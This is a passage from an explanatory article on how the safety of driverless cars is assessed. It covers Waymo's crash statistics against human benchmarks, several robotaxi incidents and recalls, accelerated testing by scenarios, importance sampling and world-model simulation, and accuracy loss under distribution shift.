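All the mileage figures above assume that the miles are independent, but a car caught in sudden heavy rain may make several mistakes in a row. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends CBI to cases where the assessor suspects that failures come in clusters.

The worst case is then a car with an unacceptable failure rate whose failures are so clustered that it fails on every mile or on none. Its chance of a clean record stays the same however far it drives, while a good car's chance slowly declines because each mile carries a tiny risk. As clean miles accumulate, the assessor's confidence in the car therefore rises, peaks and then falls. Under Salako and Zhao's formula, an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets its goal and gives clustering a 5% probability can never get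 above 94.7% confidence, however long the clean record.

A fleet that has driven only through a dry summer could behave rather like a car that fails on every mile or none, if its network cannot cope with wet roads. Paradoxically, a few failures can help, because a failure followed by a success shows that the clustering is not perfect, and with enough further miles the assessor's confidence can then approach certainty. But each failure greatly increases the distance needed, especially if several happen in succession.

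The rate may also differ between the test and later use. Koopman and Wagner warn about companies that change the software partway through a test campaign or drive mainly "easy" miles. Suppose a car causes one death per 500 million miles on motorways and one per 50 million in cities. If 90% of its test miles are on motorways, its overall death rate in the test is about a third of the human rate. If 90% of its miles in paid service are then in cities, its rate there is 1.7 times the human rate.

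Zhao and colleagues defend the assumption of a constant rate by suggesting that a simple backup system could prevent most accidents and keep the overall rate steady while the network changes. They call this only a first approximation, because a changed network makes different mistakes for the backup to catch. Strigini agrees that assumptions of constancy are normally wrong but still finds the calculations useful. If a company's mileage is too low to support its claim even under ideal conditions, the claim is certainly too optimistic.

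### Why falling disengagements are not enough

Deaths are rare, but test cars produce plenty of data on disengagements, in which a human safety driver takes over from the automated system. The system can hand over control when it detects a problem, or the driver can step in unprompted. Disengagements per mile have tended to fall as companies improve their cars, and one could extend that trend to the point where the car looks safe enough.

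In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of disengagement data from Waymo's driverless cars. They checked each model's past forecasts against what happened next and used the errors to correct later forecasts. The corrected forecasts are useful for planning tests, but in the 2020 paper the group argues against using a reliability growth trend to decide whether a car is safe.

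One problem is that disengagements depend on the driver as well as the car. A nervous driver may take over when there is no danger, and a distracted one may miss a hazard that happens to cause no harm. As the car improves, drivers may trust it more and pay less attention. Suppose a car makes ten dangerous errors per 10,000 miles and its driver catches 99% of them. That gives 9.9 disengagements and 0.1 uncaught errors. If an update halves the errors but the driver relaxes and catches only 97%, disengagements fall to 4.85 while uncaught errors rise to 0.15. A company under pressure to report fewer disengagements could also tell its drivers to intervene less.

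Better records could remove some of these distortions, but even if the failure rate is trending downward, the latest update may have made the car much more dangerous. A model fitted to earlier versions won't show this until new failures occur. The company usually wants to release the latest version, which has the fewest miles.

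## What the records of driverless fleets show

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had logged 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the vehicle) by the end of June 2026, almost reaching the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated as a minimum. Waymo's data hub lists its mileage and crashes alongside an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. The latest release, which Waymo (2026) announced on 24 September, covers Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The crash counts in the table are calculated from the hub's rates and percentages.

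| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |

### How Waymo builds the comparison

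The data on Waymo's crashes come from reports that operators of automated cars must file with NHTSA under a 2021 order. Until June 2025, they had to report any contact that damaged property, however slightly. According to Waymo's release notes (Waymo, 2025), an amendment then set a $1,000 damage threshold for crashes without injuries, although a company must still report crashes below it if its car hit something or crashed alone. Operators had to report crashes with an injury or a deployed airbag both before and after the amendment, so the change should not affect the table.

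The human figures for serious injuries come from the police, so Waymo also requests the police report for crashes that its own federal report labels serious or fatal. It counts those in which the police recorded someone as incapacitated or killed. If Waymo calls an injury moderate but the police call it incapacitating, the crash is not counted as serious, although the same crash between two human drivers would be.

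The human benchmark is the number of crashed passenger vehicles in state police records, divided by the miles people drive in the same counties. It leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little. Counting vehicles instead of crashes matters because a collision between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the human count, while a collision between a Waymo and a private car adds only one to the fleet's. In 2022, the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A fleet that crashed exactly as often as human drivers would look more than 70% worse than them if it were compared with the crash rate.

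Robotaxis often work in dense districts because that is where the customers are, and everyone crashes more there. Waymo therefore splits each city into small areas and weights the human crash rate in each area by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If a robotaxi fleet does 60% of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 4.4. A fleet with 0.7 crashes per million miles has 84% fewer crashes than that benchmark, but only 75% fewer than the unadjusted average. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the human mileage is an annual average.

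The last correction is for crashes that human drivers never report. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes do not reach the police, so Waymo divides the any-injury benchmark by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. The 32% is a national estimate and may not fit these five cities, but even without the correction, the fleet would have 74% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. The serious-injury and airbag benchmarks have no such correction, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

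### Three serious crashes against an expected 58

Three crashes is a small number to base a rate on, but the benchmark of 57.9 expected crashes is so much higher that the conclusion holds. The exact 95% Poisson interval for a count of three runs from 0.62 to 8.77. A fleet averaging 8.77 crashes would have three or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and a fleet averaging 0.62 would have three or more equally rarely. Compared with the expected 57.9, these limits give a reduction of between 85% and 99%.

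This interval accounts for chance but not for errors in counting the crashes. If three more serious crashes had gone uncounted because of the gap in the police reports, the reduction would be 90%, with an interval of 77% to 96%. The count would have to be off by far more than that for the fleet's rate of serious crashes to be close to that of human drivers.

Waymo (2026) reported 92% fewer serious crashes than human drivers at 170 million miles, and a later report (Waymo, 2026) gave 94% fewer at 220 million. These figures are all consistent with the same three crashes, so the fleet seems to have driven its last 100 million miles without another serious crash, a distance over which human drivers would have had about twenty.

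In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon, raises another doubt about the comparison by pointing out that about half of Waymo's miles in California are driven with no one in the car. He would expect a robotaxi's occupants to suffer only a third as much harm as a regular taxi's, simply because there are fewer of them. Waymo's best answer is that its cars' own airbags, which deploy whether or not anyone is on board, went off 95% less often than the benchmark, so empty seats cannot explain most of the difference.

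The benchmark includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Beating it shows that the cars are safer than the traffic they replace, but they may still not meet the higher British standard of a careful and competent driver. Nobody can calculate the crash rate of careful and competent drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they cover.

Waymo's advantage is much larger in some types of crash than in others. It had 15 injury crashes at intersections, against an expected 404, and 88 in front-to-rear collisions, against an expected 169. Front-to-rear collisions make up almost half of its injury crashes, and many are probably other drivers running into its cars. Waymo's car was stopped in 82 of the 186 crashes the company had reported in Los Angeles County by early October 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times in *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more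 crashes* (2026).

### What two deaths can show

The Los Angeles Times describes three fatal crashes involving a driverless Waymo. In San Francisco on 19 January 2025, a human-driven Tesla going 98 mph hit a line of cars at a red light, killed someone in one of them and pushed that car into an empty Waymo (Miller, 2026, *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*). In Arizona later that year, a motorcyclist ran into a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and another vehicle then struck the rider. In Dallas in August 2026, according to police, a car knocked a man into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, 2026, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*).

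The 271.3 million miles include two fatal crashes, with one death each. The Dallas crash is not counted because it happened after June and Dallas is not among the five cities. The fleet's rate is 0.74 deaths per 100 million miles, with an exact interval of 0.09 to 2.66. The US average is about 1.25, so the record is compatible with a death rate anywhere from one-fourteenth of the national average to twice it.

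The fleet's death rate is weak evidence of its safety because it is based on only two deaths and has changed quickly. In January 2026, Zipper reported a calculation by Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at Berkeley, who divided 127 million miles by two deaths and got one death per 64 million miles, which was worse than the national average. Five months later, the fleet had driven more than twice as far with no further deaths, and the rate was one per 136 million miles, which is better than average.

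The national average is also a poor benchmark. It includes freeways and country roads, and it counts each death once, no matter how many vehicles were in the crash. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because its vehicles have driven too few miles for a statistically significant result.

Waymo does not appear to have been at fault in any of the three crashes, so one could also count only the deaths it has caused, which would be zero. Zero deaths in 271.3 million miles gives 95% confidence that the rate is below 1.1 per 100 million miles, just under the national rate for all deaths. I would not rely much on that margin, because it depends on deciding who was to blame for every crash and on comparing city streets with the whole country.

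With three fatal crashes on record, Waymo's fleet would need to drive about 620 million miles in total, without a fourth, to show with 95% confidence that its fatal crash rate is below the national average. At the four million miles a week it was driving in mid-2026, it could reach that total by early 2028. When Waymo was giving only 50,000 rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it would take 20 years without a death to show that the company matched human drivers. He has since estimated that a clear comparison needs around 2 billion miles.

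### What outsiders have found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, made its own comparison from federal reports filed between 2021 and 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that the researchers first removed duplicates and incidents in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash took place. That left 736 crashes across all companies. The researchers then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. A deployed airbag made a crash reportable, for example, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene did not.

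Only 22% of the crashes passed this test. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo with no driver, or 1.28 per million miles over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the human rate as 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Allowing only for chance, the reduction could be roughly 60% to 76%. The researchers' judgement about what people report adds more uncertainty, but even if they had missed half of the reportable crashes, Waymo's rate would still be 37% lower.

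IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. Results vary more between cities, with the rate of all reportable crashes 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, on a small sample. Waymo notes that California police records miss many crashes without injuries, which would understate the human crash rate there. That may explain part of the San Francisco result, but the Los Angeles comparison uses records from the same state.

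In July 2026, a transport research programme at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans published a report that seemed to contradict all of this. According to Nessen (2026), in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*, the researchers claimed that Waymo's cars had serious or fatal crashes at 1.5 times the rate of New York's for-hire cars, based on three Waymo crashes in about 220 million miles and 16 for-hire crashes in 1.75 billion miles. The report's confidence intervals overlapped, at 0.003 to 0.040 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 0.005 to 0.015 for the for-hire cars.

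A reply in the policy magazine City Journal found a worse problem. The report used one definition of a serious injury for all New York vehicles and another for professional drivers. Across all vehicles, it had about 13 crashes with a death or serious injury for every fatal crash. For professional drivers, it had 16 such crashes and 15 fatal ones, which would mean that they almost never seriously injured anyone without killing someone. If the citywide proportion held for professional drivers, they would have had about 190 such crashes, and Waymo's rate would be an eighth of theirs. That estimate is a guess, because the true proportion for professional drivers is unknown.

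The Hunter College researchers have since retracted the comparison. An editor's note on Nessen's article says they cited discrepancies in the city's crash data and definitions. The page for Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* now describes Waymo's preliminary record as "encouraging" and still asks for a comparison with professional drivers. The request is fair, but Waymo says no public figures on taxi and ride-hail crashes and mileage would allow that comparison across a wide range of outcomes.

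This evidence applies only to Waymo. The federal order requires operators to report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS found that only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless miles. The researchers counted 50 reportable crashes for Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, and 10 for Zoox, Amazon's, but could not calculate a crash rate for either. The rate for Tesla's service cannot be calculated either. Outsiders can check Waymo's crashes against federal records, but they have to rely on the company for its mileage.

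### The Cruise dragging

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who ended up under a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi then dragged her about 20 feet to the kerb. She survived. Zipper reports that California regulators fined Cruise after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about what happened, and General Motors closed the company in December 2024.

A crash rate would not have predicted this, because it measures how often cars collide and not what they do afterwards. The IIHS researchers also lacked the mileage data to calculate a rate for Cruise. Pulling over after a crash is usually right because it takes the car out of traffic, but it is wrong if someone is underneath. Engineers could have found the problem through a hazard analysis of what information the car needs before it moves again, although they would have had to imagine another driver throwing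 a person into its path. The Dallas crash began in much the same way less than three years after the Cruise crash, which could have passed for a freak accident in 2023.

### The school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them. The Austin school district recorded 19 cases, including one in which a student was still crossing the road.

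*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation from the recall papers. Waymo had designed the software not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. The software could therefore classify a Waymo car waiting behind or beside a stopped bus as an obstruction and drive it on to clear the road. No component had failed. The SOTIF standard would call this a functional insufficiency in the specification, because the sensible rule against obstructing priority vehicles overrode the equally sensible rule to stay stopped for a school bus.

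The crash rate could not reveal the fault, since Waymo reported no collisions from these cases. Each violation added miles but no crash, so the violations very slightly lowered the crash rate. The recall covers only software released from 20 August 2025 until shortly before 5 November, so a clean record on earlier versions would not have been evidence that these versions were free of the fault. This case is a good argument for Koopman's view that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates.

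Prior analysis should have been better, because every American driving manual covers stopped school buses and testers could have staged one in an afternoon. The hard part was noticing that a rule about courtesy to buses could override a rule about stopping for them. It is not publicly known whether Waymo's engineers ever tested the two rules together.

Waymo finished updating its fleet to fix the problem on 17 November 2025 and filed a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles in December. In *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (KSAT, 2025), its chief safety officer said the company believed its cars were now better than human drivers at stopping for school buses. The statement gave no figures, and a school district cannot check the claim if it counts violations but has no record of how often a Waymo met a stopped bus. *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving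 Cars* (BGR) reports that by then Austin had seen at least five more violations after the update.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix had worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the agency says most of the incidents happened after Waymo had declared the fix complete. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, also has an open investigation.

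### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to Waymo's account in Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*, the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. *Es hatte noch gebremst* (2026), a German news report, states that in Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

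The crash rate loosely predicted this crash. Waymo's cars had seven injury crashes with pedestrians in 271.3 million miles, compared with an expected 93. At four million miles a week, the actual rate is about one every ten weeks. That average can't be used to predict that one of them would happen outside a school at drop-off time. Hazard analysis does cover this kind of crash, since a child running out from behind a parked car is a standard test for automatic brakes.

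Whether the car should have been going slower remains an open question. If brakes grip equally hard, they reduce the square of the speed, v², by the same amount over a given distance. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph removes 17² − 6² = 253, and the square root of 253 is 15.9. A car that began braking at the same point from just under 16 mph, about one mile an hour slower, would therefore have stopped before reaching the child. Waymo compared the car with an attentive human in the same situation, which does not settle how fast a careful driver would have passed a double-parked SUV with children nearby.

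BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* reports that other children and a crossing guard were nearby, and that NHTSA is examining whether the car was suitably cautious for a school area. The investigation was still open in November 2026.

### Floods and closed freeways

Waymo issued two recalls in spring and early summer 2026 over road conditions that any operational design domain should list. On 20 April, an empty Waymo slowed for a flooded road with a 40 mph limit but did not stop. Waymo then recalled 3,791 vehicles. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that regulators estimated that 100% of them had the defect, as expected when every car runs the same software. The next recall covered 3,871 vehicles, after Waymos drove onto freeways closed for construction at least 13 times.

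In November, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after more of the company's cars entered active work zones, and Waymo then stopped using freeways across the country. It filed two further recalls on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One is for closed freeway lanes, and its remedy is still in development. The other is for intersections where a police officer directs traffic, and follows a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer who then left its field of view.

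Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes. Collisions or injuries there would not have changed the 95% figure anyway, because the comparison covers only surface streets.

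## Speeding up the evidence with scenarios and simulation

Waymo took years to collect its 271.3 million miles, and a company with a new driving system has to start from zero. Electronics makers avoid such waits with oven tests. Developers of driverless cars try something similar by making dangerous situations much more common than they are on the road, usually in simulation. They then adjust the results to reflect how often those situations really occur.

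### Scenarios and exposure weights

Scenario-based testing replaces miles of uneventful driving with short situations that could go wrong. Engineers describe these situations at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a plain description, such as "a car in the next lane cuts in ahead". A logical scenario gives ranges for the quantities involved, such as a gap of 5 to 60 metres. A concrete scenario fixes every value, for example a gap of 12 metres and a closing speed of 4 metres per second, so that a simulator can run it. Engineers can add triggering conditions from a SOTIF analysis, such as low sun, as further quantities.

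Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, rate each cut-in by how hard the test car would have to brake. In the high-risk cases, it must brake harder than human drivers did in about 99% of recorded cut-ins. The researchers drew on 11,701 such recordings, selected 36 cases and ran each three times on Autoware, an open-source driving system, without a crash. They extend that result to untested cut-ins by assuming that a car that passes one case also passes similar ones. This assumption is plausible for a planner that knows where the other cars are, but much less safe for a network that reads camera images, as adversarial examples show.

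To turn passes and failures into a crash rate, engineers need exposure weights, which are estimates of how often each kind of scenario occurs. Suppose 90% of cut-ins are easy, 9% are harder and 1% are very hard, and a car crashes in none of the easy ones, 0.1% of the harder ones and 5% of the very hard ones. If testers run equal numbers of each, the car crashes in 1.7% of tests. With exposure weights, the figure is 0.059%, or about one crash per 1,700 cut-ins. The very hard cases cause 85% of those crashes, so the result depends mainly on the 1% weight, which has the least data behind it.

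*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models a drive as a series of moves between eight states, such as driving fast through an intersection with or without braking, and estimates the rates of these moves from recordings of human drivers. Some rates are based on thousands of observations, but the rate for starting to brake while crossing an intersection at speed is based on only two. Under the model's assumptions, the true value of that rate could be anywhere from an eighth of the estimate to almost three times it.

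### Importance sampling

Importance sampling applies the same correction to each simulated run. Let p(x) be the probability of a run x in ordinary traffic and q(x) its probability in the test. I(x) is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. After n test runs,

crash probability ≈ (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

The ratio p/q is the run's weight. The estimate is correct on average if every run that could end in a crash has some chance of appearing in the test.

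Suppose another driver runs a red light across the car's path once in a million trips, and testers make this happen once in a hundred simulated trips. Each trip with a red-light runner then has a weight of 10⁻⁶/10⁻², or one ten-thousandth. In 100,000 trips, the car meets 1,000 red-light runners and hits 200 of them. The 200 crashes have a total weight of 0.02, and dividing by 100,000 trips gives a crash probability of 2 in 10 million. Ordinary simulation would need a billion trips to produce 200 such crashes.

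The other 99,000 trips are not sped up this way, because their weight is about 1.01. A single crash among them would add 1 in 100,000 to the estimate, fifty times as much as all 200 red-light crashes together. Even if none of them ends in a crash, the testers can be 95% confident only that the crash probability on an ordinary trip is below 3 in 100,000, 150 times the red-light figure. Importance sampling therefore speeds up the measurement of dangers that the testers already know how to produce. If a network fails to detect a pedestrian on a quiet street, that failure is as hard to find as before. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of crashes involving automated cars happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

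### A learned test environment

In real traffic, many vehicles make many decisions, and the weight of a run is the product of the ratios for all those decisions. If testers alter 400 decisions and each raises or lowers the weight by about 10%, the final weights typically vary by a factor of seven in either direction. A few heavily weighted crashes then dominate the estimate.

Feng, Sun and colleagues avoided this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023) by altering very few decisions. They trained a neural network to choose when one nearby vehicle should make a dangerous move and with what probability, while all the others drove normally. Most moments in traffic carry no risk of a crash, so they left those moments out of the training data, which removed more than 99% of the time steps in one training experiment.

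A test of the method used a simulated car driving 400 metres along a two-lane highway. In ordinary simulated traffic, the car crashed 1.58 times per 10 million runs. In the learned environment, it crashed 3.21 times per 1,000 runs, about 20,000 times as often, and the weighted results agreed with the ordinary ones within the precision of the test. Measuring the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million ordinary runs but only 91,000 runs in the learned environment, about 2,100 times fewer. The saving is smaller than 20,000 because the weights are unequal, so it took roughly 290 crashes in the learned environment to reach the precision that about 30 ordinary crashes give.

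The researchers also drove a real car running Autoware among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. They needed 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other to reach a precision that, by their calculation, would have required more than 20 million runs in ordinary traffic. The widely quoted speed-up of up to 100,000 times comes from this comparison.

Both crash rates in the highway experiment came from the same simulator, so their agreement is good evidence for the sampling method but doesn't show whether the simulated traffic resembles real traffic. The experiments also varied mainly the other vehicles and the shape of the road, and left out weather, which strongly affects camera images.

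### The 2026 follow-up

Much of the same group has since proposed the method as a test that outside assessors could run. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Liu and colleagues simulate the streets of a test facility in Michigan. Simulated human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, close to the recorded 3.00. The researchers adjusted how often these drivers make each kind of error until the crashes resembled the real statistics, so the match is weaker evidence of realism than it would otherwise be.

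Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles, a thousand times as often as human drivers. At that rate, 10,000 ordinary simulated miles would produce about 30 crashes, so ordinary simulation would probably have been enough to measure it. The researchers also gave Autoware the true positions of all nearby objects instead of having it detect them with its sensors, so the crash rate doesn't include the effect of any errors by a pedestrian detector.

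The test was more useful for finding faults. At a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes stopped and stayed stuck if another vehicle edged in at a particular position. The developers fixed this after Liu and colleagues reported it.

A smaller test on the physical track did include perception. A Tesla running Full Self-Driving software faced a dummy child and a dummy car on robotic platforms, and passed all ten cases. If the cases were a random sample, ten passes would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence.

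### Searching for the likeliest failure

Developers who only want to find faults can drop the weights. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way to make a system fail. At each step, a learning program chooses a disturbance, such as a change in a pedestrian's pace or an error in a sensor reading. It gains points for causing a failure and loses points for choosing improbable disturbances. After many attempts, it tends to find failures that could plausibly happen. Lee (2018) applied the method to an aircraft collision-avoidance system in *Adaptive Stress Testing*.

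The method doesn't give a failure rate because it finds individual paths to failure without adding up the probabilities of all possible paths. If the most likely path has a probability of one in a billion, but 10,000 other paths each have a probability of one in 10 billion, the total is about one in a million, a thousand times the probability of the path the search found.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found that the method tended to produce crashes that no driver could have avoided and to repeat the same kinds of failure. They found a wider range of failures by building knowledge of driving into the score. Lee also describes a version that looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another, which developers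 could use to compare a network before and after retraining.

### From near misses to crashes

Instead of making crashes more common, engineers can measure events that already are. Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. A value of half a second is a near miss, and zero is a collision. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the far ends of distributions, provides a curve for extrapolating from the near misses to the collisions. For events that pass a suitably strict threshold, the chance of passing it by more than y is approximately

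(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale of the tail and ξ its shape.

Suppose a camera at a junction records 20 crossings a week with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, and the best fit is σ = 0.3 seconds and ξ = −0.1. A collision lies 1.5 seconds past the threshold, so the chance that a near miss is a collision is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. With 1,040 near misses a year, the junction should have about one collision a year. But if ξ is really zero, where the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), it should have about seven a year. If ξ is −0.15, it should have about one every ten years. A few weeks of recordings could easily be too little data to distinguish these values of ξ.

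The extrapolation also assumes that a collision is a near miss with slightly worse timing, which is often reasonable for human drivers. But a driverless car can crash because its network does not detect someone at all. It would not brake for that person, so its close calls with people it did detect would be little help in estimating how often such crashes happen.

### Simulators that generate the video

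Engineers need simulated images to test the network that processes camera images. A world model can generate these as video. It is a neural network trained on recorded driving to generate the next moments of video, given what the car does. *WorldLens* (2025) describes a loop in which the driving system receives a generated frame and chooses how to steer or brake, the simulator moves the car accordingly, and the world model generates the next frame. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports using such video to test Xiaomi's driving software.

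Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, measured how well two open world models follow the car's actions. They gave each model 400 clips with a commanded manoeuvre, such as a left curve, and used another network to identify the manoeuvre in the generated video.

| Measurement | Vista (2024) | Epona (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from real video (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
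| Videos showing the commanded manoeuvre (chance: 12.5%) | 33% | 54% |
| Videos ending within 3 metres of the commanded position | 8% | 28% |
| Longest tested time with an average position error under 1.8 metres | 1.6 seconds | 3.2 seconds |

Vista's video looked slightly more realistic, but Epona followed commands much better. Both were poor at starting and stopping, which is a serious weakness in a simulator for testing brakes. An emergency stop from 50 km/h takes about two seconds, and Vista stayed within the 1.8-metre limit for less time than that. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) likewise questions whether a better video score means a better simulator.

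The training recordings mostly show people driving normally and contain few emergency swerves, so the model has the least data on the situations that matter most for safety. Simulated road users can also behave unrealistically. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), they follow their recorded paths whatever the test car does, so a driver who would have braked in reality may run into the back of a car that stopped sensibly.

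### What the correction depends on

The acceleration factor of an oven test is based on a known chemical reaction. In importance sampling, the corresponding factor is the weight p/q, where p is the probability of a scenario in real traffic and q is its probability in the simulation. The testers choose q, but they have to estimate p from recorded traffic. If red-light runners are really ten times as common as they assumed, the estimated crash rate from this cause is ten times too low, and running more simulations will not reveal the error.

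Measuring p is easier than measuring the crash rate of a driverless car because recordings of human traffic are plentiful and remain valid when a company retrains its network. But measuring a one-in-a-million event to within 30% takes about 30 million recorded trips, and nobody can assign a frequency to a situation they haven't thought of. Salako and Muhammad note that accelerated methods typically require fully specified prior beliefs, detailed data or validated simulation models.

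The images are harder to check than the frequencies, because a network can react to differences that a person would not notice. *Beyond the Benchmark* tests a released driving model while keeping the scenes and weights fixed. The model's vehicle-detection score, from 0 to 1, was 0.420 when it stored every frame in its memory and 0.481 when it stored one every half second. If timing alone can matter this much, a simulator with realistic-looking images could still make a network perform better or worse than it would on the road.

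Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence for world models. The lowest level requires only that the video look right. Higher levels require that the simulated world respond to the car's actions, that developers state under what conditions and for how long the simulation is valid, and that they can distinguish the simulator's errors from the driving system's. The highest level requires developers to show that simulated results match real ones. Applying the levels to existing models has only begun, and the researchers say general methods for detecting when a simulation has left its valid range do not yet exist.

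Engineers can also measure the gap between simulation and reality by running the same tests in simulation and on a track. Suppose a car fails 2% of 100,000 simulated tests. In 1,000 tests run both ways, it fails 12 times only on the track and 4 times only in simulation. The 8 extra track failures add 0.8 percentage points, so the corrected failure rate is 2.8%, with a 95% interval from about 2.0% to 3.6%. This works well for failures that happen a few times in a hundred. For much rarer ones, 1,000 paired tests would probably contain no failures, and even perfect agreement would only show that the two disagree in fewer than about 3 tests in 1,000. Showing that a simulator is accurate enough to predict fatal crashes would take hundreds of millions of real miles, so using the simulator wouldn't avoid that driving.

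## How accuracy falls when conditions change

An engineer can use an S-N curve to look up how much life a part loses when the stress rises. An equivalent curve for a pedestrian detector would predict its accuracy in fog, or in a new city, from its accuracy on data its developers already have. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. In-distribution accuracy is the share of correct answers on data like the training data, and out-of-distribution accuracy is the share on data that differ from it.

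Between 2018 and 2024, researchers found that these two accuracies often follow a regular curve, but they also found exceptions. Most of the work used image classifiers, which choose one label for a whole picture and are much simpler than a complete driving system.

### Rebuilding two famous test sets

CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny images in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. ImageNet has ordinary photographs in 1,000 classes. By 2018, developers had been choosing between models on the same test images for almost a decade, so the models' high scores might have come partly from tuning to those images. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) checked this with a new CIFAR-10 test set, and accuracy fell by 4 to 10 percentage points. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested more models and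 added ImageNet.

The researchers copied the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new images from the larger collection that the original images came from, and two graduate students labelled them. For ImageNet, they downloaded photographs from Flickr with upload dates similar to those of the originals. They showed online workers grids of 48 photographs and asked them to select every picture of a given class, such as goldfish. At least ten workers saw each image, and its selection frequency is the share of them who selected it. The researchers then picked ten images per class so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original test set.

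Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, where the best went from 98.4% to 95.5%. That three-point fall almost tripled the best CIFAR-10 model's error rate, from 1.6% to 4.5%.

The ranking of the models hardly changed. AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, came 64th on both versions of ImageNet. A straight line described the results well:

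new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Tuning to the old images does not seem to explain the drop, because the newest models lost slightly less than the others even though their developers had the most chances to tune them. Chance could not explain it either, since a test set of 10,000 images gives accuracy to within about one percentage point.

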